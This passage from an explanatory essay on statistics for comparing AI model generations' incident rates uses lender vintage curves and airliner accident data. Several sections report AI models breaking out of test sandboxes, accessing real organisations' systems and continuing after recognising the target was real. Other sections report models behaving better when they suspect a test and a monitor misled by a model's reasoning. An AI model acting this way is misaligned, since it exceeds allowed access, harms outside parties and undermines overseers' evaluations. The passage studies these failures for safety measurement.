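The software studies also count discovered flaws, not harm, and a researcher may report a flaw that no criminal ever uses. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching for flaws or how hard. Search effort is the exposure here, so reports could fall simply because the searchers had moved on.

Clark and colleagues also give an example of how much the choice of comparison matters. Microsoft credited a new development process with reducing the number of vulnerabilities found in Windows Vista's first year to 66, compared with 119 for Windows XP over the same period. But XP was already six years old, they report, and had only 28 vulnerabilities in its own first year. Vista therefore had 45% fewer vulnerabilities than XP over the same dates, but more than twice as many at the same age. The same-date comparison sets a new system against one that attackers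 had studied for years, while the same-age comparison covers two different periods, and far more people may have been hunting for flaws in the later one.

### Two opposite stories from the same figures

An incident rate can depend on the model's release date, its age and the calendar date. A *period effect* is a change that affects all generations at the same calendar date, such as a new kind of jailbreak that works on every model. The calendar date is always the release date plus the age, so a model released in January can only be observed at six months old in July. More data therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of separating the effects of release date, age and calendar date.

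Suppose a company releases a model each year and measures these incidents per million sessions:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model released in year 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Model released in year 2 | – | 10 | 12 |
| Model released in year 3 | – | – | 10 |

An optimist at the company believes that each release is safer than the last and that the world is becoming more dangerous for every model. A pessimist believes that each release is worse, that models deteriorate quickly with age, and that the world is becoming safer. Both start from a rate of 10 for the first model in its first year.

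| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each later release | −2 | +2 |
| Effect of each year of age | 0 | +4 |
| Effect of each calendar year | +2 | −2 |
| First model in year 3 | 10 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 0 + 8 − 4 = 14 |
| Second model in year 3 | 10 − 2 + 0 + 4 = 12 | 10 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 12 |
| Third model in year 3 | 10 − 4 + 0 + 4 = 10 | 10 + 4 + 0 − 4 = 10 |

Both accounts also reproduce the figures for years 1 and 2 exactly. The algebra shows why. Write a for age, v for release date and t for calendar date, so that t = v + a, and let the rate be a sum of one function of each:

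rate = constant + F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

Now choose any number d, and add d × a to the age function and d × v to the release function while subtracting d × t from the date function. The rate changes by

d × a + d × v − d × t = d × (a + v − t) = 0

so the fit stays the same. With d = 4, the optimist's account becomes the pessimist's. Other values of d give infinitely many more accounts, all equally consistent with the figures. In practice analysts usually apply the formula to the logarithm of the rate or of the odds, so that the effects multiply instead of adding up, but the problem is the same. Demographers and epidemiologists know it as the *age-period-cohort problem*.

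Whatever the cause, each model's rate rises by 2 a year while it is in service. Models of the same age have the same rate, and on any given date each model's rate is 2 lower than its predecessor's. Vintage curves compare models at the same age, so here the curves would lie on top of each other. Concluding from this that the releases are equally safe assumes that the calendar date has no effect, which is only one possible explanation of the rates.

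The choice affects the company's plans. If the surroundings stop changing after year 3, the optimist expects the third model to stay at 10 in year 4 and would keep it in service. The pessimist expects it to reach 14 and would want to replace it. No analysis of the company's past incident rates can show which of them is right.

Only steady trends are ambiguous in this way. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá found a sharp jump in mortgage delinquencies in Louisiana and Mississippi in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina. A jump on one date across loans of many ages and vintages is clearly a period effect. Similarly, an analyst could recognise the effect of a jailbreak that raised every model's rate in a single week, but not that of a gradual improvement in attackers' skills over three years.

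### How lenders choose between the stories

Lenders still need separate estimates, so they add an assumption from outside the data. Fixing the trend in one of the three functions is enough, because the data then determine the trends in the other two.

Forster and Sudjianto show how easily this happens by accident. They analysed seven years of arrears in part of a credit card portfolio, from July 2004 to June 2011, using the default settings of two common statistics programs, R and SAS. R's defaults set the risk of the first and last vintages to be equal, while SAS's defaults do this for the last two vintages. The two sets of curves look completely different but fit the data equally well. The curves from R looked more plausible, which Forster and Sudjianto attributed to luck.

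They then tried assumptions that a lender might defend. If accounts older than 60 months no longer change with age, the effect of the calendar date drifts downwards over the seven years. If the vintages of the last 18 months have no trend, it drifts upwards. Neither result seemed believable for a period that included a financial crisis. They preferred to assume that risk declines gently among the oldest accounts, as frailty would predict. With that assumption, the calendar curve resembled changes in British unemployment. The choice is sensible, but it is a judgement based partly on the unemployment figures.

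Breeden assumes that good and bad times balance out over several economic cycles, so the calendar effect should have no long-run trend. The analyst first separates age, vintage and date by provisionally assuming no trend in the calendar effect, then looks for economic measures that explain that effect, such as unemployment and house prices. The analyst uses those measures to extend the calendar curve back over several decades, fits a straight line to it, and moves any slope from the calendar effect to the age and vintage effects. Breeden calls the long-run assumption a good starting point that the analyst should test and may have to correct.

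These assumptions suit AI poorly. There is no record of several complete cycles for language models, and there is little reason to think their surroundings lack a long-term trend, since customers keep connecting more tools and attackers keep learning. Assuming that age stops mattering after a while is more plausible for a chatbot with a stable group of users than for an agent that gets new permissions every month. The company can't usefully assume that recent generations are equally safe, because it is trying to find out whether they are.

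Analysts can also replace the calendar date with measurements of what changed. Forster and Sudjianto replaced 83 separate monthly effects with three economic measures based on unemployment and household debt, and their model still explained 87.9% of the variation, down from 89.5%. An AI developer could similarly record the number of jailbreaks in circulation or the share of sessions with permission to delete files. This removes the ambiguity in principle, but if the new measure also rises steadily, it is almost the same as the date, and the estimates become unreliable again.

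### Running old and new models on the same day

An AI developer that has kept an old model's weights can give that model and its newest one the same test on the same day. Neither the date nor the behaviour of the models' users can then explain a difference in the results. Lenders can't make this comparison, because they can't grant a mortgage from 2005 again under today's conditions.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with Opus 5 in this way and finds mixed results. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic tested the models as agents without the extra safeguards they have in ordinary use, so those results describe the models more than the products. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models in Anthropic's next release as the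 same underlying model with different safeguards, so a test of Mythos 5.2 doesn't directly show how often Fable 5.2 will cause incidents.

In a November 2026 comparison, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security. If all three models faced the same scenarios, the large gap between Mythos 5 and the other two must come from the models. These percentages are not incident rates for ordinary use, where such opportunities are presumably much rarer. A developer may also choose scenarios because an earlier model failed in them, in which case the test will exaggerate how much safer the new model is overall.

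Same-day tests can even measure one kind of ageing. Suppose a developer saves the jailbreaks known in January and those known in December, and tries both sets on two models:

| | January's jailbreaks succeed | December's jailbreaks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4% | 10% |
| Newer model | 2% | 5% |

The rows of the table show that attackers' progress made both models two and a half times as vulnerable. The newer model is half as vulnerable as the older one to either set of jailbreaks, as the columns show. An incident record alone could not separate these effects. The comparison is still a little unfair to the older model, because attackers probably developed many of December's jailbreaks against it.

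### When a model recognises a test

In all such tests, a model that detects the test may behave better than it would in real use. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 flagged suspected tests more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

In the following hypothetical case, two models are equally dangerous in use, but the newer one is much better at recognising tests.

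| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which it suspects a test | 10% | 90% |
| Failure rate when it suspects a test | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate when it does not | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate in the test as a whole | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Failure rate in use, without suspicion | 20% | 20% |

The test shows a fall of almost 80% even though nothing has improved. Suspicion of being tested could also explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, but only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in at least 92% of scenarios. That minimum assumes that Mythos 5 never suspected a test and that suspicion always prevented the behaviour, and under less extreme assumptions it would be higher. This is a lot to require, though not impossible, and suspicion could easily explain part of the fall. Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't measure how often it suspects one, because it may not mention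 its suspicion.

A more realistic test is harder for a model to recognize as a test. The developer can take requests that customers sent to the old model and replay them through both models, with the same documents and tools attached. This also keeps the mix of tasks identical, so the newer model doesn't look worse just because customers trust it with riskier jobs. Replaying works best for single questions. In a conversation, the customer's second message was a reply to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after a different one. An agent can't safely repeat real actions such as payments, so the developer has to simulate the systems around it, and the model may recognize the simulation. Old requests also leave out jobs that people will attempt only because the new model is more capable.

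### Assigning users at random

The most direct comparison takes place in real use, where there is no test to recognise. When a new model comes out, the developer can give it to a randomly chosen group of users and leave the others on the old one. If the groups are large, they will have about the same mix of careful and careless users. Both groups also experience the same news, attacks and holidays. The developer should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one model, because trust builds up over many conversations. Anyone who switches back should still count in their assigned group, because losing dissatisfied users from it would bring back the selection problem.

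A short trial of this kind still compares a model that users have known for a year with one they have just met. A staggered start can separate the two effects. Suppose one random group gets the new model in April, another gets it in July, and a third stays on the old model. In July the company measures these rates:

| Group in July | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|
| Old model | 8 |
| New model since April | 9 |
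| New model since July | 6 |

The two groups with the new model use the same weights on the same dates, so the difference of 3 between them comes from one group's three months of experience with the model. A trial that compared only the newcomers with the old model's users would have found a 25% improvement, but the new model is slightly worse than the old one for people who are used to it. Evidence like this could settle the dispute between the optimist and the pessimist because it measures part of the age effect instead of assuming it.

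The staggered start measures only the ageing that comes from users' own experience. A jailbreak posted online in June is available to both groups in July, so the developer needs the saved sets of jailbreaks to measure attackers' progress. Some users also have to wait for the new model, and the developer has to keep the old one in service for months. If early results suggest that one model is considerably more dangerous than the other, the developer will have to end the trial before it has measured much ageing.

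## How many incidents does a comparison between generations need?

Dividing an incident record by generation leaves fewer incidents in each group, and with few incidents, chance alone can make one model look much safer than another. A model that causes 5 incidents per million uses on average will not cause exactly 5 in every million. If incidents are independent of one another and every use carries the same small risk, their number follows the *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number is μ (the incident rate times the number of uses), the chance of exactly k incidents is

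P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

If a model causes an average of five incidents a month, there is a 12% chance of two or fewer in a given month and a 13% chance of eight or more. The same model could therefore cause two incidents in one month and eight in another without having changed.

In practice, the analyst knows the count and wants to estimate the expected number behind it. A 95% interval gives the expected numbers reasonably compatible with that count. Its lower end is the expected number that would produce a count this high or higher only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the one that would produce a count this low or lower equally rarely.

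| Incidents recorded | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Dividing both ends by the exposure gives an interval for the incident rate.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A new model often has no recorded incidents at first. The chance of no incidents is e^(−μ), which drops to 5% when μ is about 3. The 95% upper limit for the rate after n uses without an incident is therefore about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. (The table has 3.7 instead of 3 because its intervals split the 5% between both ends.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had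 treated more than 30 patients.

After 200,000 uses without an incident, a model's incident rate could still be as high as 15 per million uses. Ruling out a rate above 5 per million takes 600,000 uses without an incident.

Tests before release are often too few for this. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a failure with probability ε never appears in m tests but appears at least once in N uses after release:

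e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

If a failure happens 5 times per million uses, there is a 61% chance that 100,000 tests would not find it. Over 10 million uses, customers would encounter it about 50 times.

The rule of three is a poor basis for comparing two models. Suppose an older model had two incidents in a million uses and a newer one had none in a million. An analyst who uses the observed rate of 2 per million for the older model and the rule of three's upper limit of 3 per million for the newer one will rank the newer model as more dangerous, although it had fewer incidents. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this can make comparisons incoherent.

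Comparing the counts directly is better. If two equally safe models have had the same amount of use, each incident is equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. Six incidents would then all come from the same model about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. So by the usual 5% standard, even a new model with no incidents can't be shown to be safer until the old one has had at least six in the same amount of use.

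### Telling 5 from 10 per million

In the first example with models A, B and C, model C caused 10 incidents per million sessions and its predecessor B caused 5. After a million sessions each, the expected counts are 10 and 5. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence that C is less safe than B.

To calculate how much use would be enough, the analyst first chooses how often the comparison may go wrong. Common choices are a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally safe models, and an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of uses needed for each model is then approximately

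n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two incident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for these two choices. For 5 and 10 per million, the answer is 4.7 million uses of each model, with about 24 and 47 incidents.

| Rates per million | Uses needed of each model (millions) | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 4.7 | 24 and 47 |
| 8 and 10 | 35 | 283 and 353 |
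| 9 and 10 | 149 | 1,342 and 1,491 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 47 | 24 and 47 |

The number of incidents needed depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If incidents are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as much use to produce that number. Only the most heavily used products have enough sessions to confirm a small improvement. In the example of late reports, models J and K had corrected rates of 4.5 and 5.0 per million. Confirming that difference would take about 300 million sessions of each model, and K had only 10 million.

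A long record of the old model reduces how much data the new model needs. If the old rate is known almost exactly to be 10 per million, only about 2.6 million uses of the new model are needed to show that the rate has halved. But much of a long record comes from earlier dates, so the comparison can be distorted by period effects that a same-day comparison avoids.

### Incidents that come in groups

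These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but AI incidents often share a cause. One new jailbreak can produce dozens of incidents in a day, and one badly configured agent can repeat the same mistake for the same customer. Ten incidents from one cause provide much less information about a model than ten with separate causes.

If every incident came in a group of four, the analyst would still need about 24 groups at the lower rate and 47 at the higher to tell 5 incidents per million uses from 10. That would take four times as much use, or 19 million uses of each model. When group sizes vary, the multiplier is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of incidents, so large groups raise it most. If 20 incidents consist of one group of ten and ten single cases, the multiplier is 5.5 (110 divided by 20).

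The simplest precaution is to count groups of related incidents instead of individual ones. The developer should set the rule for grouping incidents in advance, since merging a new model's incidents afterwards would improve its record.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records of cybersecurity tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic had written in its instructions that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

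Three incidents in 141,006 runs are about 21 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 62. The incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test affected the same organisation. Counting runs instead would give 43 per million and an interval of 16 to 93. That interval is too narrow relative to its rate because the four runs weren't independent, and the multiplier for groups of four, one and one is 3. Even the three incidents had a common cause, since all happened in environments from the same company with the same kind of error. The interval of 4 to 62 therefore accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the next tests will be configured differently.

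These figures don't measure how often incidents happen to customers, because the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products and their task was to break into a simulated target.

The post also doesn't give the number of runs per model, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a rate for each generation. One incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, one involved Claude Mythos 5 and one involved an internal research model. If Opus 4.7 accounted for 100,000 of the runs and Mythos 5 for 20,000, their rates would be 10 and 50 incidents per million runs, and swapping the run counts would swap the rates. Even with the actual run counts, we probably couldn't rank the two models, because with one incident each, the upper end of each model's interval is 220 times the lower end.

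The post compares what the models did once there were signs that the target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that the target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided it was in a simulation after all. Only the newest, the research model, stopped. Anthropic writes that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident because these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. That caution is justified, because if exactly one of three models stops and chance decides which, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be the newest.

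In September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, involving the early version of Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. This incident can't simply be added to the other three, because it came from transcripts outside the original search. Dividing all four by the 481 million transcripts of the wider search would give 0.008 per million instead of 21, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The new case also fits poorly with the pattern of improvement, because the Opus 4.6 version was the oldest of the four models, yet it tried eight times to abandon the task after its intended target became unreachable. A fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

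Anthropic also replayed the research model's run from the point where it recognised a real company. The model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky. The July post had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they met was simulated. The September assessment attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Such a revision can change an incident record, because a developer that leaves operational failures out of a model's count might have excluded these cases in July and included them in September.

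To get more data, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran several models through them. One measured severely harmful actions in a hacking exercise that the model could not solve within the rules. Another measured attempts to leave a sandbox during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
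| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking exercise had 150 runs. If that means 150 independent runs per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is far too large to be chance. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 could be chance, since equally safe models would differ by that much about 8% of the time. The newest models clearly improve on Mythos 5 in both simulations, but on Opus 4.7 only in the second. Anthropic cautions that the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and that a model which concludes it is in a simulation is correct here.

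More runs are useful only if they are new. In a related experiment, Mythos 5 was questioned at various points in its original run. Anthropic notes that more samples from the same points would add little precision because the answers are highly correlated.

### Borrowing from other generations

Analysts can get larger incident counts by pooling related models, such as two releases with the same weights and slightly different system prompts, but they can then no longer see a difference between those models. If B and C had equal use, pooling them would give a rate of 7.5 per million and hide the fact that one model's rate is twice the other's.

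*Partial pooling* is a compromise. It moves each generation's rate towards the average of its family, and moves it furthest where there is least data. In a common version,

adjusted rate = (incidents + m × family average) / (uses + m)

where m is the amount of use that the family average counts for. Suppose earlier generations averaged 6 incidents per million and m is 2 million uses. A new model with 12 incidents in its first million uses gets an adjusted rate of (12 + 12) / 3 = 8 per million instead of 12. An old model with 100 incidents in 20 million uses hardly moves, from 5.0 to 5.1.

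The value of m should reflect how much the true rates of earlier generations varied. Here, an m of 2 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 per million in those rates. If the rates varied more, m should be smaller, because the family average then predicts the next model's rate less accurately. With only four or five earlier generations, nobody can estimate this variation well.

In the example, partial pooling narrows the new model's 95% interval from 6–21 per million to about 5–11.5. Much of that precision comes from the assumption that the new model resembles its predecessors. If it has an ability they lacked, such as making payments, the assumption may be wrong when a warning matters most. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method has the same weakness. Publishing the unadjusted rate as well lets readers see how much the adjustment contributed.

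Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that prior information is especially valuable when there have been no incidents. They warn that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, and they think it is better to use assumptions that candidly reflect one's beliefs than to choose conservative ones.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often prefer conservative methods. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed one for using an old system's failure history to assess a replacement believed to be better. In methods of this kind, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then adopts the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software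 Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may not be independent, which would suit grouped AI incidents. The approach can help a company decide whether a new model is safe enough to use, but it is less suited to finding out whether the model is an improvement, because confidence in an improvement is one of its inputs.

### Counting near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but didn't. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched the records of other internal tests for similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models had used various sandbox configuration errors without compromising any outside system.

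Near misses are more common than incidents, so comparing their rates takes fewer uses. If there are 20 near misses for every incident, telling 100 from 200 near misses per million uses takes about 235,000 uses of each model, instead of the 4.7 million needed to tell 5 from 10 incidents per million. But comparing near-miss rates only works as a comparison of incident rates if near misses turn into incidents equally often in both generations. Suppose an older model has 200 near misses per million uses, 5% of which turn into incidents, and a newer, more capable model has 100, 15% of which do. The near-miss rate has halved, but the incident rate has risen from 10 to 15 per million uses.

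The number of near misses also depends on the monitor used to detect them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A generation with more persuasive reasoning could therefore have fewer recorded near misses without being any safer. The count also depends on how near misses are defined, since a false police tip that lands in a spam folder could count as either an incident or a near miss.

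Developers can also test for rare failures with fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside the model to sample more from unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting a small probability into a product of larger ones. If a one-in-a-million failure has three stages, and one case in a hundred gets through each stage, a few thousand samples per stage can replace many millions. Auditors miss a real danger if the estimate is too low and waste time if it is too high. These methods estimate how often a model fails on the chosen prompts, which may differ greatly from what customers ask.

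### Checking the record every week

A developer won't want to wait for 4.7 million uses if a new model is causing trouble, but checking repeatedly with an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14% over five evenly spaced checks and about 19% over ten.

A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. One of the oldest, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how well two possible rates explain the record. To decide whether a new model's rate is 5 or 10 per million, the score is

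score = 0.69 × incidents − 5 × millions of uses

Each incident raises the score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 10/5, and each million uses lowers it by 5, the difference between the two rates. The developer raises an alarm if the score reaches 2.77 and accepts the lower rate if it falls to −1.56. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. Six incidents in the first 250,000 uses give a score of about 2.9, which is enough for an alarm. On average the test takes about a million uses, compared with 1.6 million for a single test with the same error rates.

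If the test raises an alarm after six incidents in 250,000 uses, the observed rate is 24 per million. That probably overstates the model's true rate, because the test stops when the record looks worst, so the developer should not publish it as the final rate. Late reports are a bigger problem. The test clears a model after about 312,000 uses without an incident, and a popular model may reach that number in a day, before any reports could have arrived. The developer should count only uses old enough for most reports to be in.

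### When a model is replaced too soon

Some models will never be used enough for a reliable comparison. Suppose two successive agents each handle 500,000 runs a month and stay in service for four months. Their 2 million runs each would give a little less than a 50% chance of detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 incidents per million. Reaching 4.7 million runs each would take more than nine months. The old model may remain available elsewhere, as GPT-4o did, but its remaining users will differ from the earlier ones.

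The developer can keep adding late reports to both records and publish the intervals even if they overlap. Airbus requires a minimum amount of use before it shows accident rates for a generation of airliners. A similar rule for AI models would prevent misleading early figures, but a short-lived model might never reach the minimum. The developer can also compare the latest two or three releases, combined, with the two or three before them. This may show whether the product line is improving, but not which release made it better or worse.

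Finding no clear difference does not mean that two models are equally safe. If each has had 10 incidents in the same amount of use, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about 0.4 to 2.7, so the newer model's rate could be nearly three times the older one's. A company that wants to call a release "no worse" should decide in advance how much worse it would tolerate. If the two models are equally safe, the company needs about 95 incidents from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 50%. At 10 incidents per million runs and 500,000 runs a month, a model would take about 19 months to reach that number.

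## What have records split by generation shown?

Jet aircraft stay in service for decades and make millions of flights a year, so analysts can compare generations even though fatal accidents are very rare. The manufacturer Airbus publishes such a comparison every year. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, its February 2026 report, gives a fatal accident rate over ten years of 0.14 per million flights for generation 3 and 0.04 for generation 4. Generation 3 made 41% of all flights in 2025 and generation 4 made 59%.

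### Four generations of jets

Airbus groups aircraft by technology, not by the year they were built. Generation 3 began in 1980 with electronic cockpit displays and computers that manage navigation. Generation 4 began in 1988 with the Airbus A320, and aircraft in this generation use fly-by-wire, in which computers transmit the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3 and the Boeing 787 in generation 4, although the 737 MAX is the newer design.

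Airbus plots each generation's accident rate by calendar year rather than by age, so these are not vintage curves. It shows a rate only from a generation's tenth year of service, and only for years with more than a million flights. Generation 4's curve therefore starts in 1997. The same ten-year rule would exclude every AI model now in use. At a million flights a year, one accident would produce a yearly rate of 1 per million, which is 25 times generation 4's current rate.

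The minimum also hides how a generation's rate changes at the end of its life. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017), generation 2's lowest sustained rate was about 0.7 per million. Its ten-year average had risen to 1.86 by 2016, when only 468 of these aircraft remained, making 0.2 million flights a year. Part of that increase may be chance, and part may be because the operators still flying such old aircraft differed from earlier ones, much as GPT-4o's last users in ChatGPT differed from its earlier users. The 2026 edition applies the minimum, and its curve for generation 2 stops at 1.11.

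The current rates are based on few accidents. The totals in the two editions imply that generation 4 made about 160 million flights from 2016 to 2025, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights means about six fatal accidents. Generation 3 probably made around 140 million flights and had about 20 fatal accidents. If the two generations were equally safe, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

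The size of the gap depends on what counts as an accident:

| Accidents per million flights, ten-year average | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| Fatal accidents, without those that harmed only people on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| Accidents that destroyed the aircraft (hull losses) | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.4 |

The hull-loss figures make older aircraft look somewhat less safe than they are. Airbus points out that an aircraft loses value with age, so its owner may write it off after damage that would have been worth repairing a few years earlier.

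### How much does fleet renewal contribute?

Airbus expects the overall accident rate to keep falling as generation 4 aircraft account for a larger share of flights. Kitagawa's method, applied to the two editions, can estimate how much this shift has contributed so far by separating it from changes in each generation's own rate. Generation 2 has no current rate, so the calculation uses its earlier rate.

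| Generation | Share of flights, 2016 | Share of flights, 2025 | Fatal accident rate, 2016 | Fatal accident rate, 2025 | Effect of changed share | Effect of changed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | about 0% | 1.86 | – | −0.011 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.9% | 41% | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.018 | −0.023 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 59% | 0.09 | 0.04 | +0.007 | −0.027 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.153 | 0.081 | −0.022 | −0.050 |

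The overall rate fell by almost half. Fleet renewal lowered it by 0.022, about 14% of its 2016 level, and the rest of the drop came from improvements within generations. Half of the renewal effect came from retiring generation 2 aircraft, which accounted for only 0.6% of flights in 2016.

These figures are rough because they combine ten-year accident rates with traffic shares from a single year, and because Airbus rounds the rates, so 0.04 could be anything from 0.035 to 0.045. The calculation also understates the effect of renewal, because airlines replace aircraft within a generation too. When an airline replaces an old A320 with an A320neo, any gain in safety appears in the table as a lower rate for generation 4.

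At current rates, each additional 10% of flights moved from generation 3 to generation 4 would lower the overall rate by 0.01. Replacing all of generation 3 would halve it, from 0.08 to 0.04. This assumes that generation 4 aircraft would be as safe as they are now when flown on generation 3's routes by its operators.

### Are the newer aircraft the cause?

Airbus has an interest in the answer because its aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025. Its rival Boeing publishes accident rates by aircraft type, which allows a check. The figures in the table below come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and the rates cover each type's whole time in service.

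| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Fatal hull losses per million departures | All hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11 | 3 | 1.86 | 3.41 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family, original version | 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Airbus A320neo family | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The original A320 family and the 737-600 to -900 compete for the same customers and belong to different generations, yet their records are practically the same. The comparison slightly disadvantages the A320, whose record includes about ten earlier years when flying was more dangerous for everyone. Even so, it suggests that much of the gap between the generations comes from other aircraft. Generation 3's average depends heavily on which of its types are still flying. The rates for the newest types are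 also uncertain because the counts are small, with two fatal hull losses for the 737 MAX and one for the A320neo family.

Operators and routes also differ between generations. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft aged 20 to 34 years. A CRJ-700 collided with an army helicopter, a Boeing 747-400 freighter left the runway and hit a ground vehicle, and an MD-11 freighter lost an engine during takeoff. Fly-by-wire seems unlikely to have prevented the collision or the engine loss. Two of the three aircraft were freighters, so a fair comparison would need separate rates for cargo and passenger flights.

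The best evidence for Airbus's explanation is the type of accident that has become rarer. Fly-by-wire should mainly prevent pilots from losing control in flight. Over the last ten years, generation 3 had about 0.06 fatal accidents of this type per million flights. Generation 4 had none, and by the rule of three its true rate is probably below 0.02. Airbus's *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* credits fly-by-wire for this difference. Loss of control accounts for more than half of the total gap of 0.10 between the generations, so the technology probably explains a good part of it. Better training or richer airlines would presumably have reduced other types of accident as well.

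Generation 4 also had a lower rate than generation 3 at about the same age. In 2016, after 36 years in service, generation 3 had a rate of 0.19. In 2025, after 37 years, generation 4 had a rate of 0.04, almost five times lower. But both generations' rates fell by 0.05 between those years, so part of this gap probably reflects changes over time that affected both. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for the long decline in accidents.

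### The missing crash

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, lost engine thrust and crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Airbus leaves the crash out of its statistics because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Boeing also leaves it out, so its table lists no hull losses for the 787. The three fatal accidents that both companies count for 2025 killed 83 people, so their figures omit about three quarters of the year's deaths.

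The omission affects the ten-year rate less than the rate for 2025 alone. Correcting it would give generation 4 about seven fatal accidents instead of six and raise its ten-year rate by 0.006, to between 0.04 and 0.05, which is still about a third of generation 3's. The 2025 rate for all generations together would rise by a third, from 0.09 to 0.11.

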